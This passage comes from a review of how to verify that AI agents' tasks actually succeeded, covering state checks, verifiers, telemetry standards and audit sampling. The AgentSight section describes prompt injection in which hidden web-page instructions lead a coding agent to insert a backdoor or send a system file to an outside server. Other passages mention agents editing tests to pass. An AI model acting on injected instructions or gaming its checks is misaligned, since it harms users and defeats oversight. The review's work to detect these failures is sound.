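Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a layer of code around the tools, that checks the postcondition before it repeats a call. A small Gemini model ran two simulated tasks with injected faults. At the highest fault level in the customer-activation task, an agent that simply retried succeeded in 64% of runs and duplicated an effect in 72%. With the wrapper, the figures were 100% and 20%. In the invoice task, the wrapper raised success only from 96% to 100% but cut duplicates from 76% to 20%. Most of the benefit there did not show up in the final success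 rate.

In a separate comparison, a version that checked the state but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 72% for the full method and about 58% for the plain agent. Most of the gain seems to come from checking the state before acting again. The evidence is limited because the main test had 25 runs per condition, there were two tasks, both simulated, and the team wrote the verifiers by hand.

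The published algorithm also calls the verifier only after an ambiguous response. If the tool returns success, the wrapper accepts it without checking. This would help to prevent a duplicate change after a timeout, but it would miss the flight that lands at 11, or a half-written row that came back with status code 200. Covering those cases would also require a check after every successful call, which would add one read each time.

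### Approved and established outcomes

A postcondition states what must be true, but it usually leaves open what else may have changed. EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, compares all the changes an operation makes with those that the application approved. In their main example, the application approves one change to invoice 4711:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

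The database contains a trigger, a stored rule that runs automatically when a table changes. When the invoice changes, this trigger also inserts a notification. The outcome that EffectMatch establishes from its records is therefore

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

A postcondition requiring only that the invoice be paid would pass. EffectMatch instead gives one of three verdicts:

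- **Exact**: the evidence covers every change within the monitored boundary, and E = A.
- **Diverged**: the evidence covers every change, and E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate**: the evidence does not establish that it covers every change.

The verdict on the invoice is *diverged*, and EffectMatch reaches it in time to prevent the damage:

1. It checks that the approval is still current, and that it can observe or block every route by which the command could change something.
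2. It runs the command in a private transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo.
3. Recording triggers on the tables log every write, including the one that the notification trigger makes.
4. EffectMatch compares E with A, finds the extra notification and undoes both changes.

A command can return success while an invoice stays pending. Many outside services offer no way to hold a change for inspection before it takes effect. With these services, EffectMatch can only check the outcome afterwards and stop the steps that depend on it, but it cannot undo a payment.

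Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could do the same job before execution. They built 38 pairs of operations that looked identical beforehand, but one operation in each pair would cause a hidden extra change. A reviewer who sees only the request has to treat both operations alike, so approving the correct one means approving the faulty one too. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 pairs and held back 30, which stopped 30 faulty operations and 30 correct ones. A more capable reviewer would face the same trade-off, because the request did not contain the information needed to tell the two operations apart. A check after execution distinguished them in all 38 pairs.

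In twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, the team injected faults such as omitted writes and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results. A workflow that undid its changes whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117, because none of these faults produced an error. In a larger test on 206 tasks, that workflow also discarded 21 of 618 correct results because the runs had hit an error and recovered. EffectMatch kept all 618.

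Checks that cover only the requested goal can miss an extra change, as a status code can. In another benchmark, the team altered 12 runs by adding a reminder that the user had not requested. All 12 still passed the benchmark's own checks, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

These results come from a restricted set-up. The PostgreSQL version works only with tables, triggers and functions that an operator has registered, and administrators must keep permissions stable while it runs. People specified the approved outcomes in advance for the twelve business tasks and three database tasks. In the test on 206 tasks, the approvals came from saved results of earlier correct runs, which a company would rarely have for new work. In all 108 trials with live agents, the agents produced the right result before EffectMatch judged it. Those trials show that the system can work alongside real agents, but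 they did not test whether it catches agents' mistakes.

### Withholding suspect answers

An agent that only reads data leaves no change to inspect, and often nobody has written down the right answer. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, check such answers for consistency. Their system, SilentGuard, relies on invariants, which are statements that hold for any service that applies its filters correctly. For a count of records that meet conditions X and Y, the invariant is

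N(X and Y) + N(X and not Y) = N(X)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them frozen. A correct service returns 30 frozen liver samples, 90 unfrozen ones and 120 in all. If the service ignores the filter for freezing, it returns 120 for each query, so the frozen and unfrozen counts add up to 240 instead of 120. The harness sends the two extra queries needed for this check itself. If a result fails the check twice, the harness withholds the number from the agent, and it accepts only counts that have passed.

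Dip and colleagues tested this on counting tasks with injected faults. Each faulty service returned status code 200 and the same wrong number every time the agent queried it. The table shows averages for seven open models.

| Treatment | Wrong answers with a fault (%) | Correct answers without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| Warning that the check failed | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
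| Harness withholds the value | 1.7 | 84.9 |

The agents had noticed the warnings but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing them to abstain helped a good deal on average, although the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% between models. Having a model judge block answers without seeing the extra queries did not help; 70.8% were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when the judge had seen them.

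The newest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded better to a warning alone. It gave a wrong answer in 89.4% of faulty runs without a guard and in 11.3% with a warning. But the warning lowered its accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. Two related models, Terra and Luna, still gave wrong answers in more than half of their faulty runs with the warning. With SilentGuard, all three models gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of faulty runs.

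SilentGuard achieves this by abstaining, not by recovering the right answer. In the open models' faulty runs, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in nearly all the rest the agent answered that the count could not be determined. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of runs have one, the published rates imply that an unguarded agent gives about 68 correct and 22 wrong answers per 100 tasks, while an agent with SilentGuard gives about 65 correct and 2 wrong. Losing three correct answers to avoid twenty wrong ones is worthwhile for a medical database, but perhaps not where wrong answers do little harm.

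Trying to repair answers proved riskier. Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault after finalizing the design, and ran 216 tasks through the harness alone. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, compared with 132 without a guard, and all 53 came from faults that kept the invariant true. A version that tried to work out the right count by another route returned 79 correct answers to SilentGuard's 41, but it also returned 102 wrong ones. It marked 49 wrong repairs as verified, and a user could not have told them from correct ones.

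Agents recover more easily when a check identifies the mistake. On nine real services with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The gain came from a simpler check that compares each request with the service's published list of parameters. This check rejects a misnamed filter before the request goes out, so the agent can correct the name.

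These checks test whether a service answered the request it received, not whether the request served the user's purpose. Forgetting to send a filter doesn't violate an invariant, so the search for Tuesday flights in Ana's case would have passed.

### Checking a robot's work

In *PhyAgentOS*, Liu and colleagues apply the same separation to the robot whose gripper closes on empty air. When the controller stops, a component called the SessionVerifier makes its own judgment:

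V(G, S₀, S_T, τ, H) → {success, failure, replan}

*G* is the goal with its acceptance criteria, *S₀* and *S_T* are the states before and after the run, *τ* is its record, and *H* is relevant history. The verifier needs the starting state because a picture of a cup on a shelf does not show that the robot put it there. The verifier can also correct a false alarm, such as when the controller reports a failed grasp but an accidental push has moved the object to its destination.

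Recovery guided by the verifier raised success rates by 7.2 to 9.2 percentage points for three control models, each tested in 250 simulated kitchen episodes. But the team used the verifier only after an episode had failed, so these tests don't show how often it would accept an empty gripper as a success. Some of the failed episodes would probably also have succeeded on a second attempt without a verifier.

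Checking the result of a robot's task is also harder than querying a database, because there is no authoritative record of where the cup is. The verifier depends on cameras and on software that turns images into statements such as "the cup is inside the cabinet". If that software makes a mistake, the verifier's result may also be wrong.

### Who states the purpose

Someone has to write the postcondition, since Mansoor and colleagues accept that a system cannot infer it from a call alone. This takes less work when many tasks share a rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel whatever part of an order has not yet shipped. Her phone has arrived, but its case has not shipped. The rule approves cancelling the case and refunding its price of 35, and it requires the delivered phone to stay as it is. A refund of 36 fails. The company can reuse the rule for other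 customers, so it needs to write one rule for each kind of request rather than one for each request.

Ana's request is less routine, and a model might have to draft its postcondition. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well agents write such checks. In all 36 configurations, the checks were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records the team analysed, most false rejections came from checks that rejected everything, often because the agent had added a requirement that the task did not justify. For Ana, a check might require a particular flight number and so reject a different flight that also lands at 7:40.

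The agents' own tests often missed this because they included only solutions that met the unjustified requirement, or never confirmed that the check could accept any solution at all. Before anyone relies on a draft check, it should accept at least two different good results and reject a bad one. Ana could also confirm the draft herself, since reading "land by 8:20 on Tuesday and refund any difference" takes her a few seconds, far less than reading a trace.

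### Purposes without a readable state

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what is required to check fully whether a task's purpose was met. Its grader uses no model judge and requires nine conditions to be met, including the exact permitted change of state and no unrequested change. This works because the tasks are synthetic and the team fixed the correct decision, the evidence for it and the permitted final state in advance.

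A company can check that an e-mail meant to calm an angry customer was delivered once, to the right person, and named the correct refund, but no field records whether it calmed her. That outcome should stay *unknown* until she replies or someone asks her. Otherwise the company will gradually come to treat passing the checks as the goal, especially if it also ranks its agents by them.

Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model could interpret states that ordinary code cannot read. This extends the check to more tasks but brings back the weaknesses of model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, cites a test in which one produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on mathematics problems, whose answers are surely easier to judge than tone.

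### The cost of checking and late outcomes

Comparing states is usually fast. EffectMatch added about a millisecond to a typical business task, and its check of the monitored routes added about 15 milliseconds in a separate database test. These times exclude model calls and delays at outside services. SilentGuard used more tokens than a model judge but took less time, 18.9 seconds per faulty run compared with 47.2. Waiting for an update to appear or for a person to answer can take much longer.

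A check is worth its cost if

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · K

Here *p* is the share of apparent successes that are false, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *L* the loss prevented by each catch. On the right, *c* is the cost of one check, *f* the share of good results that it wrongly rejects, and *K* the cost of each false alarm. In Advani's airline tasks, *p* was about 11%. If a check catches 90% of false successes, each of which would cost 50 euros, and raises a false alarm costing 5 euros on 5% of good results, it is worth running as long as it costs less than about 4.70 euros per run. If a mistake costs only ten cents, almost no check that involves a person is worth the money.

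Some outcomes appear only weeks later, so a quick check can't settle them. An evaluator can instead split the postcondition by date. On Monday the airline's record can show that Ana's new flight lands early enough, on Tuesday she knows whether she reached the meeting, and in three weeks her card statement shows the refund. Until each date, the verdict on that part is *unknown*. Mansoor and colleagues tested this third verdict only on simulated faults within a run, so extending it to weeks is a reasonable inference but has no experimental support.

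Waiting for every final outcome is not possible either, since Ana has to fly before her card statement arrives. She has to rely on the airline's record instead, with the same caution that applies to Prentice's surrogate endpoints. If the record lists a refund as due, and later statements show that such refunds usually arrive, acting on the record is sensible. A change in how the airline processes refunds would require comparing its records with card statements again.

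### Who checks the verifier

A verifier can itself run without an error and still give the wrong verdict. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for a verifier made of ordinary code. It must execute correctly, its conditions must represent the task, and the model under test must not be able to interfere with it. Wu's 67 checks that ran an empty program failed the first requirement, and a check that only looks for a booking fails the second. A verifier fails the third if the agent can edit the tests.

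Expert-written verifiers also have faults. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official tests of several benchmarks by running flawed solutions through them. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output that a review had found defective. In another benchmark, the evaluator for a task about finding genes whose activity differs between samples counted only the true genes when it calculated precision, so an agent could add any number of wrong genes without penalty.

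If every verifier needs another verifier, the checking never ends. Adding more checks of the same kind helps little, because they make many of the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Checking a verifier does not require ever more elaborate software. Testing whether it rejects a flight landing at 11 is much easier than booking the right flight, and a team can keep a collection of such known cases and run them whenever the verifier changes. Known cases won't show how often the verifier is wrong in everyday use, though. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that using a verifier's scores to flag runs gives no guarantee about how often the resulting decisions are wrong.

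To measure that, a team needs a sample of runs whose outcomes someone has established in another way. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 flight changes, and the team calls 100 of the travellers, chosen at random. If the change made four of them miss what they were travelling for, the best estimate is that 4% of accepted runs failed, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%. The team also has to sample rejected runs to learn how much good work the verifier rejects. For a purpose like Ana's, the calls need no further check, because she knows whether she was in the meeting at nine.

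## Recording both levels in a monitoring system

An outcome check's result is most useful when it is stored with the trace of the run it evaluates. Current monitoring systems are better equipped to store the trace than the outcome. They group spans into traces and traces into sessions, and they record each span's status, duration and, for model calls, token counts. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, compares 17 monitoring tools by the metrics, logs and traces they collect. The comparison has no column for whether the user's task succeeded, although the survey notes that most of these tools have added functions such as evaluations.

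### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define a shared vocabulary so that different tools can read the same trace. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a separate span, named *invoke_agent*, for a call to an agent. The span can record the agent's name and version, the model, a conversation identifier, the finish reasons, and counts of input, output and cached tokens. Its status follows OpenTelemetry's general rules for recording errors.

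The conventions make recording the text optional because it often contains personal data. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a trace includes the full content of prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results only if the operator opts in. By default, a trace of Ana's run would show four successful calls but neither her request nor the flight the agent chose.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a standard event for recording a judgment, *gen_ai.evaluation.result*. The event must name the evaluation and can hold a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a free-text explanation. It should point to the span of the operation it evaluates, so an engineer can attach a verdict on the whole task to the *invoke_agent* span. However, the event has no field for the judge's identity, the evidence or the purpose. OpenTelemetry only carries the verdict,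 so another program or person has to reach it.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. Version 1.38 added the evaluation event, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 had just replaced the format for recording chat history, so software written for the old one would look for messages in the wrong place. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0, in June 2026, moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository. On 21 August that repository still had no official release and was labelled "Development", according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry.

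Task-level records are even less developed. The current conventions include an operation for running a workflow, but its span describes the execution, not whether the workflow served its purpose. In *Unified semantic conventions for tasks, workflows, pipelines, jobs*, a proposal open in early 2025, svrnm argued against defining tasks and workflows for AI agents alone, since build pipelines and scheduled jobs have them too. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, uses OpenTelemetry but lists retry details, failure categories and assessments of output quality as still missing from agent telemetry.

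### Why spans don't add up to a verdict

A run's success can't be computed from its spans, as Ana's two possible flights show. The run with the flight that lands at 7:40 and the run with the flight that lands at 11 produce the same four statuses. Any formula that uses only the statuses gives both runs the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. Durations and token counts don't help, because they can be the same too.

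Passing errors upwards has the same limit. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, tells its users to copy the error status of a failed tool call to the parent span. This helps a developer who starts at the top of a trace to find the failed call, but it doesn't show whether the task succeeded. The run in which the change request timed out would be marked as an error, even though Ana still made her meeting. Copying errors also can't account for missing steps, such as the 70 pages that the SkillHorizon agent left undone, because those steps have no span and therefore no status to copy.

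Sometimes the trace contains the necessary facts, but the monitor has no rule for interpreting them. Wang and colleagues describe a patient who asks an agent to reschedule an appointment and to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every call can return a success code. The spans record the order of the calls, so a rule that forbids cancelling before confirming would catch this error. It is harder to catch the error in their second example, where an agent that processes expenses classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The calls and their order are correct, but the mistake is in the content, which the trace may not include.

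When a span is marked as an error, the cause may lie in a different step. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent checks the refund policy, correctly finds the customer eligible, and passes this on in a field called *reason*. The refund service expects *refund_reason_code* and rejects the request with a 400, so the error appears on the refund call although the policy step caused it. These two steps are adjacent, and the log contains a warning about the mismatch. Steinder and Franke describe a longer gap, in which an outdated memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. They point out that OpenTelemetry's spans do not record how fresh a memory was. Their example is an illustration, not a measurement, but it shows why an engineer who looks only near the error can miss the cause.

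They also note that there is no agreed unit to observe. A single model call is too small, a full run takes a lot of work to examine, and judging how an agent usually behaves requires many runs of the same task, which a live system rarely has.

### AgentSight and the gap between intent and action

Even a step that has a span may have done more than the span shows. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions while tidying up code, then inserts a backdoor, a concealed way into the program. A monitor inside the application records a successful "execute script" call, and an operating-system monitor records a program writing to a file. Both records are accurate and neither looks suspicious. Zheng and colleagues call the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions a *semantic gap*.

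AgentSight tries to close it by recording both sides from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program captures the text that passes between the agent and its model, at a point where it is not encrypted. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways:

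- It follows which program started which, back to the agent.
- It looks for actions shortly after a model's response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It matches file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the actions.

A second model reads the combined record and explains anything that looks wrong.

In one test, hidden instructions on a web page, disguised as part of building the software, made a coding agent read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average and by 4.9% at most. But Zheng and colleagues support its accuracy with only three case studies and give no error rates, so it is unclear how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise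 a false alarm.

AgentSight would detect little in Ana's case, because the agent decided to book the flight that lands at 11 and did book it. The mismatch is between the agent's intent and Ana's purpose. The booking is also stored in the airline's database, which a monitor on the agent's machine can't observe.

### A record for Ana's run

A record that covers both levels must therefore include the user's purpose as well as the agent's steps. The table shows such a record for Ana, assuming she made her request on Monday morning and needs 40 minutes to get from the airport to her client. The last column shows which fields OpenTelemetry already provides.

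| Field | Entry for Ana's run | Standard place in OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, and whose it is | Ana: attend the client meeting on Tuesday at 9:00 and get back any price difference | None |
| Postcondition | (a) Flight lands by 8:20 on Tuesday. (b) Total refund equals the drop in price. | None |
| Status of each step | Search: no error. Booking change: no error. Refund: no error. E-mail: no error. | Span status |
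| Task verdict | **Failure**: (a) is false, (b) is indeterminate | Label of the evaluation event |
| Evidence | Airline's reservation record, read on Monday at 10:20: arrival Tuesday 11:00 | None, except free text |
| Who judged | Program "arrival check", version 3 | None |
| Time of verdict | Monday 10:21 | Time of the evaluation event |

The task has failed even though every span is marked successful. The refund condition is still undecided because the airline has not yet sent the money, but another condition is false, and one false condition makes the whole postcondition false.

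The purpose and the postcondition need their own timestamps to show that they predate the agent's first action. Each condition also needs a deadline for judging it. The evidence should come from a source that the agent can't edit, for the same reason that Steinder and Franke want audit logs that agents can't modify. The name of the judge matters because a program that reads the airline's database deserves more trust than a model that has read only the transcript. If the success rate jumps in the week a new version of the judge is introduced, an engineer can use this field to check whether the agent improved or the judge became more lenient.

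Until a standard is finished, a team can store such a record by attaching an evaluation event to the agent's span and adding the missing fields as custom attributes. OpenTelemetry lets whoever builds the evaluation choose the labels, so "indeterminate" is as valid as "pass". Other tools will not be able to interpret the custom attributes, and the team may have to rename them if the conventions later define equivalent fields.

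### No verdict is not a success

The verdict on situated task success should be *indeterminate* until somebody has checked the outcome. A span's status can reasonably default to "no error" because the software would normally have detected one, but no software detects by itself that Ana will miss her meeting.

Suppose that of 1,000 runs, a team has judged 300 and found 270 successes and 30 failures. A dashboard that counts every unjudged run as a success will show 97%, although only 90% of the judged runs succeeded. The judged runs alone establish much less. If *s* is the number of known successes, *u* the number of indeterminate runs and *n* the total, the true success rate lies between

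s / n and (s + u) / n

which here means between 27% and 97%. Narrowing that range takes either more verdicts or a random choice of the runs to be judged.

Wrongly counting unjudged runs as successes also raises the reported success rate when a team judges fewer runs. If the same team judges only 100 runs and finds 10 failures, the rate on its dashboard will rise to 99%. Counting unjudged runs as failures would instead make an evaluation backlog look like a sharp drop in the agent's performance.

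A judge can also malfunction, and the evaluation event has a field for errors in the evaluation itself. A run with such an error should stay indeterminate, because otherwise it may count as a pass, as Wu's 67 empty checks did.

### Verdicts that change

A verdict that was right on the available evidence may still need to change. A cancellation on Monday night can turn Monday's success into a failure, and moving a meeting to noon can turn a failure into a success. The evidence itself may also turn out to be wrong.

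The system should add each new verdict to the record without deleting the old ones, and keep the time and evidence for each. If someone overwrites Monday's verdict, nobody can later explain why the company told Ana that day that everything was fine. The old verdicts also show how reliable early evidence is. If 20 of 500 success verdicts based on the airline's record change to failure within a week, an early success verdict is wrong about 4% of the time, and the team can decide whether to wait longer.

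Because verdicts can be revised, a report that "ninety per cent of September's runs succeeded" is incomplete unless it also gives the date of the count and the number of verdicts still open. Spans don't need these details because the facts they record are complete when the step ends. The evaluation event can arrive later because it refers to its span by an identifier.

### Counting the four cells

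A team that keeps both levels in one record can count how often they agree. The invented figures below cover 1,000 flight changes, where a program checks every booking against its postcondition.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every span green** | 880 | 60 | 20 |
| **At least one error** | 25 | 15 | 0 |

An alarm triggered by errors would find 15 of the 75 known failures, but it would also go off for 25 runs that ended well. Errors are still informative, since 15 of the 40 runs with an error failed (38%), compared with 60 of the 940 green runs with a verdict (6%).

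A run that finishes without errors but fails the task is urgent if the user can still be helped, as Ana can on Monday. The alert should include the failed condition and the evidence, because the trace alone will look fine. A run that has an error but completes the task can usually wait for a weekly review, which may show that one service is unreliable and that the agent is making up for it. Timeouts are an exception because the successful result may hide a duplicate payment. An indeterminate verdict should also raise an alert once it passes its due date, so that difficult cases don't stay open indefinitely.

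A team would soon ignore sixty separate alerts in 1,000 runs. Grouping them by the condition that failed might reduce them to three or four problems, such as late arrivals or missing refunds. The team should also track, for each version of the agent, the share of error-free runs that still fail the task. If that share rises from 6% to 12% after an update, an error-free run has become a less reliable sign of success, and a dashboard of error rates would not show the change.

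For some failures, an alert after the run is too late. Wang and colleagues tested this by running an agent three times on each of 32 small tasks, such as updating the correct one of two orders. They introduced a wrong decision into 72 of the 96 runs and scored the final result separately from whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations. Repairs after the run raised correct final results from 25% to 99%, but the share of runs that avoided unsafe operations stayed at 50%. A repair could restore an order that the agent had wrongly changed, but the change had still happened and remained on the permanent record. When a monitor could interrupt the agent during the run, 87.5% of runs avoided unsafe operations. The monitor recognized all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms in the other 24, but we should expect it to be less accurate on faults that were not planted. The experiment is also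 a reason to record rule violations in a separate field from the verdict.

### Auditing green runs

Many tasks have no database that a program can read to check the outcome, and people can examine only a small share of the runs. A random sample is then enough to estimate how many failures the green spans hide. Of 10,000 runs, say 9,800 are green. The team picks 200 of these at random, establishes what became of each, and finds 30 failures, or 15%. Applied to all green runs, this suggests about

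0.15 · 9,800 = 1,470

hidden failures. A different sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different number. One common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, with *p* the share found, *n* the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 failures in 200, the interval runs from about 10.7% to 20.6%, or roughly 1,050 to 2,020 of the 9,800 green runs. The interval is wide but precise enough for a decision, because even at its lower end the hidden failures would outnumber the 200 runs with errors by at least five to one, even if all 200 had failed.

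If the team audited four times as many green runs (800) and again found 15% failures, the interval would narrow only by about half, to between 12.7% and 17.6%. An audit of 200 runs that found no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% (a one-sided 95% limit), or nearly 150 hidden failures.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for auditors' mistakes or runs whose outcome they cannot establish. If 10 of the 200 runs remain indeterminate, the failure rate in the sample is between 15% and 20%, even before accounting for sampling error. Dropping those 10 runs would be justified only if they fail about as often as the others.

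### Directing extra audits

A random sample finds few failures for the effort, since nothing had gone wrong in 170 of the 200 runs audited above. Simple detectors can find more by flagging, for example, green runs in which the agent called no tools, handled fewer items than the user listed, or listed the same folder repeatedly. A simple classifier trained on earlier verdicts can also flag such runs, as in Advani's study.

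Suppose a detector flags 980 of the 9,800 green runs, and half of the flagged runs failed. The table uses an assumed total of 1,470 failed green runs.

| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 490 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 8,820 | 980 | 11% |
| All green runs | 9,800 | 1,470 | 15% |

Auditing 200 flagged runs will reveal about 100 failures instead of 30, giving the engineers more to repair. But if the team audits only flagged runs, it will miss the kinds of failure behind the other 980, two thirds of the total. It also can't estimate the overall failure rate, because applying the 50% rate from flagged runs to all green runs would give 4,900 failures, more than three times the true number.

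Both samples together work well if the team weights them by the size of each group:

0.1 · 50% + 0.9 · 11.1% ≈ 15%

The second term can come only from the random sample, because the detector never selects those runs. The random sample also shows what share of failures the detector flags. About 10 of its 30 failures will be runs that the detector flagged, so the detector finds about a third of all failures. If that share falls to a tenth after an update to the agent, the failures have changed and the detector needs new rules.

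The extra audits should be added to a fixed random sample, even a small one, and not replace it. Teams will always be tempted to drop the random audits once the detector works, because they look wasteful. Engineers will then fix the problems the detector reports, its alarms will become rare, and the dashboard will improve. In the example, fixing every flagged failure would still leave 980 failures among the green runs, and no one would be looking for them.

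### What the record costs

**Privacy.** A user's stated purpose can reveal more than anything else in a trace. Ana's record shows whom she is meeting and when, and other users will ask agents about illnesses or debts. AgentSight goes further and reads everything an agent sends to its model. A company can reduce the risk by storing only the result of each condition ("lands by 8:20: false") and a reference to the airline's record instead of a copy. It can also delete the text of the request soon after the verdict, but then nobody can later correct a mistaken verdict. TinyFish, a software company, considers OpenTelemetry's reluctance to store content reasonable for developers looking for bugs but inadequate for auditors who have to reconstruct who authorized what. One compromise is to keep full evidence only for audited runs, restrict access to it more tightly, and tell users that it is kept.

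**Labelling effort.** If it takes 15 minutes to establish the outcome of a run, 200 audits take 50 hours and 800 take 200 hours. Asking users takes less time. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of teams with agents in production had no formal benchmark and relied on feedback from experts and users, or on comparing versions in live use. Voluntary answers are biased, though. Suppose the true failure rate is 15%, and 20% of users whose task failed reply when asked about the outcome, but only 5% of the others do. Then about 41% of replies will come from users whose task failed. Choosing users at random and following up with those who don't reply is better than relying on volunteers.

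If a refund takes three weeks to appear on a card statement, a faulty agent can mishandle thousands of requests in that time. Until the refund appears, the team has to act on the conditions it can judge early.

Once managers reward teams for the share of successful tasks, Goodhart's law applies to the verdict as it did to the error rate. A team could write postconditions that are easy to meet, such as "a booking exists", choose a lenient judge, or leave awkward runs indeterminate. A reviewer can use the record to detect some of this by reading the postconditions, comparing judges, and asking why the number of indeterminate verdicts is growing. The random audit gives more protection if the auditors work for someone else and start from what the user asked for, not from the team's postconditions. They would mark Ana's run a failure even if the team's only postcondition had been a flight on Tuesday.
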